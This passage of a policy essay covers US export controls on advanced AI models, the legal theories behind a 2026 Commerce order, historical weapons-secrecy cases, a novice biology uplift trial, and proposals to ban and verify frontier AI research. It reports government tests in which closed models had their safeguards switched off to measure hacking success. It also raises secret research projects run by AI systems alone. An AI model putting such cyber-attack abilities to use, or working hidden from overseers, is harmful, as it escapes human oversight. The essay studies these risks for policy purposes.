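Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown thought the models' hacking abilities gave a factual basis for that concern, but knew of no precedent for applying the provision to every foreign person regardless of country. The government could reply that a foreign spy can open an account under a false name from anywhere, so blocking only the listed countries would achieve little. That is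 a reasonable security argument, but it stretches a provision written for particular countries.

The second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asking whether Commerce had first gone through the interagency and public notice process that the act requires. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't need one. That answer fits the military-intelligence provision better than the one on emerging technologies.

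It was also unclear what Commerce was controlling. The 2025 rule had covered model weights, but Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. A model would count as technology under the act only if it were necessary for developing, producing or using some item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify any such item.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

When a customer in Toronto sends a prompt to Anthropic's model Fable, the model runs on a server and sends back text. The customer never receives the weights or the source code. Even if the model is a controlled item, the Commerce Department has to show that this exchange exports it.

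BIS had taken the opposite position for years. It concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power over the internet is not in itself an export. A 2011 opinion applied similar reasoning to cloud companies that employ foreign network administrators, and a 2014 opinion dealt with customers abroad who use software on a provider's servers without downloading it. Mayer Brown summarises all three as holding that remote access is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Commerce can reverse such opinions, but they were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

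The deemed export rule supports the same conclusion because it excludes object code. A foreign student in Ohio could receive a complete copy of a program as object code without triggering a deemed export. The student gets much less from Fable, which returns only answers. The exclusion does not cover object code sent abroad, so for the customer in Toronto it is only an analogy.

Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have copied its models' abilities this way. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, access to the model can eventually transfer something valuable.

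The Harvard Law Review essay answers that Commerce does not count the mere possibility of access as a release, even when someone could reverse-engineer a program's source code from its object code. Distillation is a stronger reason to limit customers who send millions of suspicious queries than to cut off someone who asks Fable to correct a spreadsheet.

The essay accepts that giving Anthropic's foreign engineers direct access to the weights is probably a release of technology. The part of the order covering these engineers had the strongest legal basis, but it was among the first parts that Lutnick lifted for Mythos.

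The essay also suggests that Anthropic could invoke the exclusion for published software, since Fable was widely available. That argument seems weaker, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable but had not given anyone a copy to pass on.

### Could a single answer be controlled?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the government's legal authority plausible. It also raises the possibility of treating individual answers as technology. If a model's answer explained how to build a listed missile guidance set, and the explanation was not already public, the answer would contain the same information as an engineer's emailed instructions, and nobody would need to decide whether the model itself had been released. An article in Just Security argues that current models can probably produce information controlled under both the arms-export and the dual-use rules.

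This theory is legally stronger than the idea that all access is an export, but it would not support Lutnick's order. He required a licence for the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help someone make. The control-list entry closest to Fable's disputed answers is probably the one on technology for developing intrusion software, but that entry exempts information shared to get a flaw fixed.

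Enforcing the theory would be hard as well. A company would have to check each answer against the control list, know the user's nationality, and determine whether similar information was already public. Export officials normally review a described item going to a named recipient, but an AI company doesn't know what its model will write until a user asks.

The Treasury Department's sanctions powers may suit online services better, since its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred using those powers against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

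### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June the company sued the government in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the order and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the authority Congress gave it, and that Fable and its answers were exempt as informational materials. The second claim looks weaker, because that exemption belongs to the sanctions statute and Commerce had relied on a different one. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review, which would have been an obstacle for any plaintiff.

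No court ruled on these claims before Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. The case was then probably moot because Legion had got what it wanted, although Legion could argue that the threat remained because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit. It had called the order a misunderstanding and negotiated. It had reasons to avoid a fight, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Bove notes, and investors would worry about a government that could shut down its main products.

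### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that would give Commerce clearer authority. The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026), which the House debated on 12 January 2026, would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

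The sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told the House that existing export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, a Democrat who supported it, said more cautiously that the law did not "explicitly cover" such access. These statements count against Lutnick's theory, though judges usually give little weight to what legislators say about an older law while debating a new one.

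The bill could cover much more than Chinese companies renting chips. Its text applies to any foreign person, although one supporter described it as covering people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. If Commerce validly controlled a model, the definition would seem to cover a French student in Boston who sent prompts to a server in Virginia. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval.

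The House passed the bill in January with support from both parties. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), it was still awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, and Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate.

### What Commerce did next

Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to write more rules on releasing advanced models. For now, he pointed to an executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how officials could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

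That threat makes the scheme only partly voluntary. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the order, another developer released new models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, because officials had asked it to. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could make the process more predictable by publishing a temporary control-list entry with technical limits, so that every developer would know which models worried the government.

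### China's controls on algorithms

China also restricts exports of AI technology, through a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with permission or not at all. In August 2020 the government added technology that analyses people's data to recommend content to them. The Trump administration was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the change meant ByteDance would need permission to include its recommendation algorithm in a sale.

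The same laws came up when Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, the maker of an AI agent. The company began in China and had moved its headquarters to Singapore earlier that year. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the purchase complied with its rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. If engineers developed the technology in China and took it with them to Singapore, the export may have happened months before Meta made an offer.

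Chinese companies have meanwhile continued to publish the weights of some of their strongest models for anyone to download. China's controls have therefore hindered foreign buyers of Chinese AI companies more than foreign users of Chinese models.

### Hosted models and published weights

Anthropic could obey Lutnick's order within hours because it controlled access to the models. Officials could check compliance without inspectors, since anyone who tried to use Fable could see that it was unavailable. The order stopped new answers everywhere but could not undo the release of those customers had received in the first three days.

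No company could do the same with published weights. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that businesses can run on their own computers, and advertised access without borders. Lawfare treats this and two other announcements as responses to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the order could have affected only the timing and advertising of the release. If someone found a dangerous ability in GLM-5.2, a letter to Z.ai would not remove the copies already downloaded.

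Open models are still weaker at hacking than the best closed ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test by the British and American governments of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in about 20 on average. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than these figures suggest.

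Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without leading AI companies keep open models as a hedge, because the United States has shown that it can cut off even its allies without notice. If enough foreign customers follow that advice, future orders like Lutnick's will restrict fewer of the people they target.

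## Whether controlling knowledge slowed weapons programmes

Governments restrict weapons knowledge hoping that it will stay secret and that anyone without it will progress more slowly. Whether a secret leaked is a poor guide to whether it delayed anyone. Britain kept Clifford Cocks's cipher secret, but researchers at MIT invented it independently four years later. Soviet spies got the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still took four years to build a copy.

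### A bomb design from public sources

Between 1964 and 1967, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which a few young physicists tried to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. "Nth country" was the term for whichever state might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published the project's redacted records.

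The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden, another physicist, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team could use only unclassified publications, computing and technical help. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because an expert's reaction might have revealed that they were on the right track. Howard Morland later tested his guesses about the hydrogen bomb by watching for such reactions. The team held security clearances because any weapon design they produced would itself be Restricted Data.

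The laboratory expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years. They had chosen a plutonium implosion bomb, the harder of the two wartime types, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Their device would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck, and a machine shop could reportedly have made it from the details they gave. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

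Nobody built the bomb, so the public has to rely largely on such opinions. According to the Nuclear Museum, two experts critiqued the design, but censors removed so much of the critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the objections were. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They had Livermore's computers and library, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Their report also listed possible security leaks they had noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature, so their sources may have included some secrets that the rules were meant to exclude.

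The experiment also assumed that the country could get plutonium. The report put the cost of a reactor and processing plants at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff.

By the mid-1960s, secrecy probably couldn't stop a country with good physicists from designing a basic fission bomb. It may have worked better earlier, because the Nth Country Experiment team used a large technical literature published since 1945. It may also have worked better for hydrogen bombs, since the team saw no way to design a credible one without a test explosion.

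### What stolen designs were worth

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet designers who set out to copy it included some of Europe's best physicists and had Stalin's full support, but they took slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

Britain also tried to copy the American design. British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, and Fuchs later worked for the British programme, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American help. Britain took longer than the wartime project had, and its bomb differed significantly from the American one.

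These delays are hard to interpret because both countries also had to build reactors and make plutonium, and the Soviet Union had to do it in an economy wrecked by war. Fuchs's information may have saved Soviet designers a good deal of time but shortened the whole programme by less.

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked on centrifuges in the Netherlands for the enrichment company Urenco, and in the 1970s he stole centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, cites news reports that China also gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks the Chinese gift barely sped up Pakistan's programme, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. That judgement doesn't cover the centrifuge designs, which probably mattered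 more because they helped Pakistan enrich its own uranium for bombs.

Khan later offered Libya a complete system for producing weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it and suspects the Libyans would have depended on their supplier for every skill they lacked.

### Skill that documents leave out

In 1995 the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, attributed these difficulties to the need for tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. They argued that much of weapons design depends on such knowledge, so even with good blueprints a new team has a lot to learn by trial and error.

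Physicists on the wartime bomb project expected design to be easy once they had the material, so one of them, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

Livermore had similar trouble in its early years. According to Dennis, its designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge when the laboratory opened in 1952, but their first two nuclear tests fizzled, and one was too weak to knock down the tower holding the device. The tests failed partly because the designers were trying new materials and unfamiliar designs. Dennis estimates that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such people at the height of the Cold War.

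Mackenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because the skill would disappear if designers died without training successors. But they accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb reasonably quickly. Such a bomb would be enough for many governments and for any terrorist. Dennis claims more cautiously that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme and makes it more expensive but doesn't stop it.

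If skill spreads mainly through people, restricting help should delay a programme more than restricting documents would. Iran reportedly brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators. Rules against assisting foreign programmes, such as those that Allen Ho and Loral broke, target this kind of teaching.

Biological weapons depend even more on skill, because living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) drew on the American and Soviet programmes to argue that, even with the right information and expertise, success depended on intangible factors, such as how well scientists shared what they had learned. For a later book of the same name, she interviewed scientists from both programmes and studied archives on other state and terrorist efforts. She found that the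 work was slow and expensive, and rarely achieved what its sponsors expected, however much they spent.

But the American and Soviet programmes were trying to make weapons for armies, and a terrorist might accept a much less capable weapon. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest ways of misusing biology need only basic laboratory skills. Tacit knowledge can also become less of an obstacle over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories can now buy a machine that does most of the job.

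### Centrifuges without foreign help

The same thing seems to have happened with the gas centrifuge. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, studied the histories of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that, by his count, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with only modest technical and human resources.

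Kemp thinks controls have sometimes been useful. Access to technology was a real barrier until the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary manufacturing caught up with what a centrifuge required. He thinks supply controls still make it harder to get high-performance centrifuges and to make bomb material by other methods, but that they can't stop a determined country from building a centrifuge good enough to make material for a weapon.

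Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the remaining obstacle is knowing how to run a research and development programme. Libya failed at this, and Iraq may have. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion about biology. Export controls can also do the most damage to badly managed programmes, because these can't easily work around a missing part or instruction.

Kemp's finding counts against the idea that the need for tacit knowledge kept centrifuges out of reach, since so many countries evidently acquired the skill. It is weaker evidence about the bomb itself, because some countries that developed centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon.

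### Why secrecy is hard to credit on its own

Many countries, including Italy and Sweden, had reasons other than ignorance to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks most states judged that good economic and security ties with countries such as the United States were worth more than a bomb. Norms against nuclear weapons also helped. Nobody can measure how much secrecy would have slowed a government that never tried to build a bomb.

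Governments that did try usually faced secrecy, export controls and diplomatic pressure together, and many also faced inspections. The missile regime's record is hard to interpret for the same reason. Each measure can also make the others more effective. If missing information adds two years to a secret programme, for instance, inspectors have two more years to find it and diplomats have longer to negotiate, but the delay would achieve little if nobody were looking for the programme.

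The effect of secrecy also depends on which task it delays. Suppose a country needs six years to make enough plutonium and three years to design a bomb, and does both at once. Secrecy that doubled the design time would not delay the bomb, but secrecy that added a year to plutonium production would. If the graphite measurement that American scientists withheld in 1940 mattered a great deal, this may be why, since it affected Germany's choice of reactor. Secrecy about the basic bomb design probably delayed states less, because they had to make their own material anyway. It could delay terrorists more if they had stolen the material.

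Materials are less of an obstacle in biological weapons programmes, because germs multiply and a small sample can be enough. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University, regards knowledge as the greater obstacle, according to the university (2024). If much of that knowledge is tacit, keeping papers secret protects only part of it.

### Skill inside working software

Weapons laboratories have long put some of their knowledge into software. Their programs for simulating nuclear explosions can run to a million lines, but designers insisted to Mackenzie and Spinardi that the programs did not replace human judgement. According to Dennis, between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests were meant to check the programs rather than a particular weapon, and designers were often happy if a prediction came within 25 per cent of the result. Anyone who stole such a program would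 therefore still need someone who could judge when its predictions were unreliable.

An AI model's weights contain more of the skill than a written description does. Training gives a model abilities that its developers can't write down as instructions, much as practice does for a person. Copying the file copies those abilities too, whereas Soviet engineers with Fuchs's description of the bomb had to develop the skills it lacked themselves.

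Keeping an AI model's weights secret can prevent more than keeping a blueprint secret, especially for hacking, because a model can carry out much of an attack itself. For a biological weapon, somebody still has to do the laboratory work, unless a machine can do it. AI might help them by answering questions and spotting mistakes, as an experienced colleague would. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was sceptical of this in 2024, arguing that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve.

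### Trials with laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 153 people with little laboratory experience. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. This trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading models, without the usual safety filters, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without a teacher on five tasks that together modelled how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

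AI made no measurable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 AI users (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6 per cent). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others), though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide uncertainty range from a 26 per cent reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

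So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Its planners had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to do so. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Success at the tasks would therefore not show that someone could make a weapon alone.

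Some results fit the tacit knowledge argument. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. AI users also became less convinced over time that the models were helping. But more than half of those without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

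Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice, which may partly explain why AI helped so little. They concentrated on a task that began with choosing the right ingredients and method, which a person can do entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 AI users as choosing the right ingredients, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41 per cent rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

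The 41 per cent figure may overstate how well everyone else would have done, since people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Still, the novices' lack of practical skill may have been a smaller obstacle than the headline result implied. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find that AI helps novices more.

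That prediction rests on testing the models' advice, and better advice may help more with some tasks than others. A September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists were using AI heavily but getting less help from it in the laboratory, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. But trained scientists already know much of what a novice would ask, so AI could help novices more.

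## What a ban on AI capabilities could take from these cases

A ban on dangerous AI capabilities might restrict research, model files or access to a running model. The ten cases include precedents for all three, but these varied widely in how well they worked.

| Case | What it forbade | How a breach could come to light | What the courts allowed | Did the information stay contained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
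| Restricted Data (since 1946) | Passing on nuclear weapons information, whoever created it | Inventors' own reports, patent filings, informers | No appeal court has ruled on privately created secrets | Basic bomb designs, no; some weapon and enrichment details, apparently yes |
| *The Progressive* (1979) | Printing an article on the hydrogen bomb | The magazine sent out drafts | A trial judge blocked it; the government then dropped the case | No |
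| Cryptography research (1978 and 2026) | Disclosing inventions under secrecy orders; in 2026, officials made only requests | Patent applications, companies' own reports | No ruling on either episode | 1978, no; 2026, too early to tell |
| Encryption software (1990s) | Exporting most encryption software without a licence | Public postings, company sales | Judges disagreed, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion | Free programs, no; commercial products, partly |
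| Gun files (since 2013) | Posting files without a licence; in New Jersey, giving them to unlicensed residents | Public websites | Dismissal of the challenge, without deciding whether the files are speech | No |
| Deemed exports | Revealing controlled technology to foreign nationals in the United States without a licence | Tips, contracts, company visits | Convictions under the similar arms-export rules | Unknown |
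| Missile technology (since 1987) | Exporting listed software and know-how without a licence | Companies' disclosures, investigations | No ruling on speech, because the companies settled | Partly |
| Intrusion software (since 2013) | Exporting the tools that control spyware without a licence | Leaks, outside researchers | Little tested | Sales continued |
| Bird flu papers (2012) | Sending a manuscript outside the EU without a licence | A conference talk, a journal submission | A trial court upheld the rule; an appeal court annulled that ruling | No, because the government granted the licence |
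| AI models (2025 and 2026) | Exporting closed weights; giving foreign persons access to two models | Anyone could see that the models were off | No ruling before the government withdrew the order | The weights, apparently yes; answers already given, no |

The rules worked best on organisations that needed licences, customers or official goodwill. Enrichment companies, software exporters and Anthropic mostly obeyed, even where the government's legal position was doubtful. An order to one publisher did not affect copies that other people held.

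Officials seldom discovered a breach by inspection. They usually learned of it from a publication, a leak or the people responsible.

Courts have settled little. In the hydrogen bomb and *Bernstein* cases, and again in June 2026, the American government dropped or changed the restriction before a court issued a final ruling. This left most of the government's powers intact, but a new law on AI would have no firm precedent.

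Secrecy lasted longest when few people could repeat the work. IBM and the NSA kept a method of attacking ciphers from academics for about 16 years, and the details of the SILEX enrichment process seem to have stayed secret since 2001. AI research fits this pattern poorly, because many more people do it and have published much of it.

### The 2025 draft agreement

The most developed proposal for restricting AI research is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and fear that it could cause human extinction.

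The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

These limits would weaken over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would need approval to train it. Progress can also come suddenly, as it did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the computation needed about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress.

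Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

1. training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop;
2. ways to train models on scattered computers or to evade the limits on computing power;
3. advances in manufacturing AI chips;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. An international body would sort restricted research into controlled work, which governments monitor, and prohibited work, which they must prevent. Members could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The body could change the definitions, so a project that was legal one year might be prohibited the next.

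The closest precedent in the draft is the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule for nuclear information, which lets a citizen have an idea for a weapon but forbids passing it on. Article VIII goes further and would forbid the research itself. The draft also cites deemed exports, the arms-export rules and patent secrecy, which mostly restrict what people do with information they already have. Scher and colleagues write that the arms-export rules prevented wider private development and use of cryptography until 1996. This overstates their effect, since Americans could write, sell and use strong encryption at home throughout that period.

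Better precedents for stopping research relied on consent or money. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to fund peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists. The center may be the more useful model, because weapons skills spread largely through people and a ban would put many AI researchers out of work.

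### What American law would allow

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, had already examined with Alex Mark which restrictions American courts would uphold. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and argue about, but not a model's trillions of weights, which nobody discusses one by one. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans let engineers exchange ideas, though this doesn't make its lift shafts protected speech.

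In Mark and Scher's view, a law classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, which courts would uphold only on hard evidence of harm. A licensing scheme for releasing models would be easier to defend if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and required the government to justify each refusal.

If a court treated the licensing rules as restrictions on what a model may output, the government would have to show a compelling interest. For this point, Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that they were about to attack the United States. The analogy is incomplete because that case concerned help for named groups, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights doesn't choose who downloads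 them.

Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress must pass a new law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Even with that authority, an AI regulator could be slow. A significant new rule may go through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with one to six months of public comment in between. Getting permission to collect information from companies can take more than 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive many of these requirements, though a court might be more suspicious of an agency that can rewrite its rules without public comment.

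The opinions Mark and Scher rely on support some of these predictions better than others. *Bernstein* does little to support their comparison of weights to object code, and *Corley* partly contradicts it. According to Krause, the Second Circuit presumed in *Corley* that the First Amendment protects object code as well as source code when one programmer sends it to another. Krause's own test supports Mark and Scher more strongly, at least for ordinary releases.

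*Bernstein* is also more troubling for a research ban than they acknowledge. Judge Fletcher, writing for the Ninth Circuit, complained that the government was "intentionally retarding the progress of the flourishing science of cryptography". Officials did so to keep reading foreign messages, whereas slowing the science would be the main purpose of Article VIII. Fletcher's opinion was withdrawn and is not binding, but other judges may share her view.

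The law on licensing procedures is less settled than Mark and Scher's list of safeguards suggests. The Ninth Circuit noted that Supreme Court justices had disagreed over whether the government must always be the one to go to court. All three judges in *Bernstein* thought the rules on prior restraint apply even to a licensing scheme that doesn't target particular ideas. But Mark and Scher cite a later Supreme Court decision in their favor, a 2002 ruling on park permits that excuses such schemes from the usual procedural safeguards.

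The hydrogen bomb case supports a research ban less than it might seem to. Mark and Scher observe that the government then had direct evidence of the bomb's destructive power, and that nobody had yet demonstrated anything comparable for AI. But nobody in 1979 doubted that hydrogen bombs were destructive. The dispute was about whether an article would help someone build a bomb, and Judge Warren thought only that it "could possibly" do so. Even with clear proof that some AI systems are dangerous, the government would still have to show what a particular paper adds to the danger.

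Their claim about Congress remains untested, because no court ruled on whether existing law supported the June 2026 order.

### Twenty-eight ways to look for forbidden research

A research ban also needs some way to catch people who break it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how people use known chips, and three for keeping capable models and methods from spreading. They include paying whistleblowers, stationing auditors inside companies, and running sting operations. Five of the 28 aim to prevent violations rather than detect them, for example by teaching researchers the rules or keeping capable models from spreading.

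Early research is difficult to control because it needs so little equipment. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. The draft agreement would require clusters to be in a monitored facility only if they were at least twice that size, so researchers could do much of the prohibited work on computers they never had to declare.

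However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a new method is of limited use until someone trains a large model with it. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors, or an automated system, review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods. This review could catch a group that tried to use a method it had discovered in secret. It is more promising than searching for the idea itself, but it fails if the group has a large secret data centre, which Scher regards as the hardest problem.

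Scher trusts intelligence agencies and whistleblowers most to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. International inspections have a weaker record. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has done so.

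AI systems may soon do most AI research. Governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring these systems than to monitoring people. But a secret project would then need only chips and a capable model, with no scientists who might reveal it.

Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in the same proportion, efficiency would grow by 1 to 12 per cent a year instead of tripling. Progress might well slow by less, because the people who carried on could be unusually determined or have AI systems working for them.

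### The case against a ban

Rediscovery is a serious objection to any ban that relies on secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic made their cryptographic discoveries separately, and a training method that needs only eight chips may be rediscovered just as easily. Defenders of a ban can answer that it would also reduce the number of people looking for such methods, but that depends on other countries enforcing the ban too.

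Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a pact between China and the NATO countries in which no member can switch off another's chips, so the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice so that they could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

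Restrictions may also push people towards tools that nobody supervises, as Gomes (2026) argues about models with published weights in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, says that only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the chips AI needs. For many of the others, downloading a model is the main alternative to depending on a foreign company. Gomes's evidence that restrictions drive activity underground is indirect. One example is a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade controls but also that the authorities sometimes catch them.

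A ban could also hurt defenders. The original control on intrusion software covered private reports of security flaws, and the June 2026 order took a model away from organisations using it to fix such flaws. A ban could hinder AI safety research too, because a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. The draft's category of controlled research could allow such work, but someone would have to decide which projects belong in it.

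Secrecy would make that decision harder to check and could make the ban harder to end. One option Finke considers is to relax the limits when a council of experts agrees that development has become safe, but experts can't easily agree about results that nobody is allowed to publish.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. They reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more dangerously, in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This argument will mostly persuade readers who already expect superintelligence soon.

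### A paper, a file and a service

Suppose a company in California invents a training method that cuts the computation a model needs by two thirds. Its engineers write a paper about the method, use it to train a new model, and sell access to that model online. The company now has a paper, a weights file and a hosted service.

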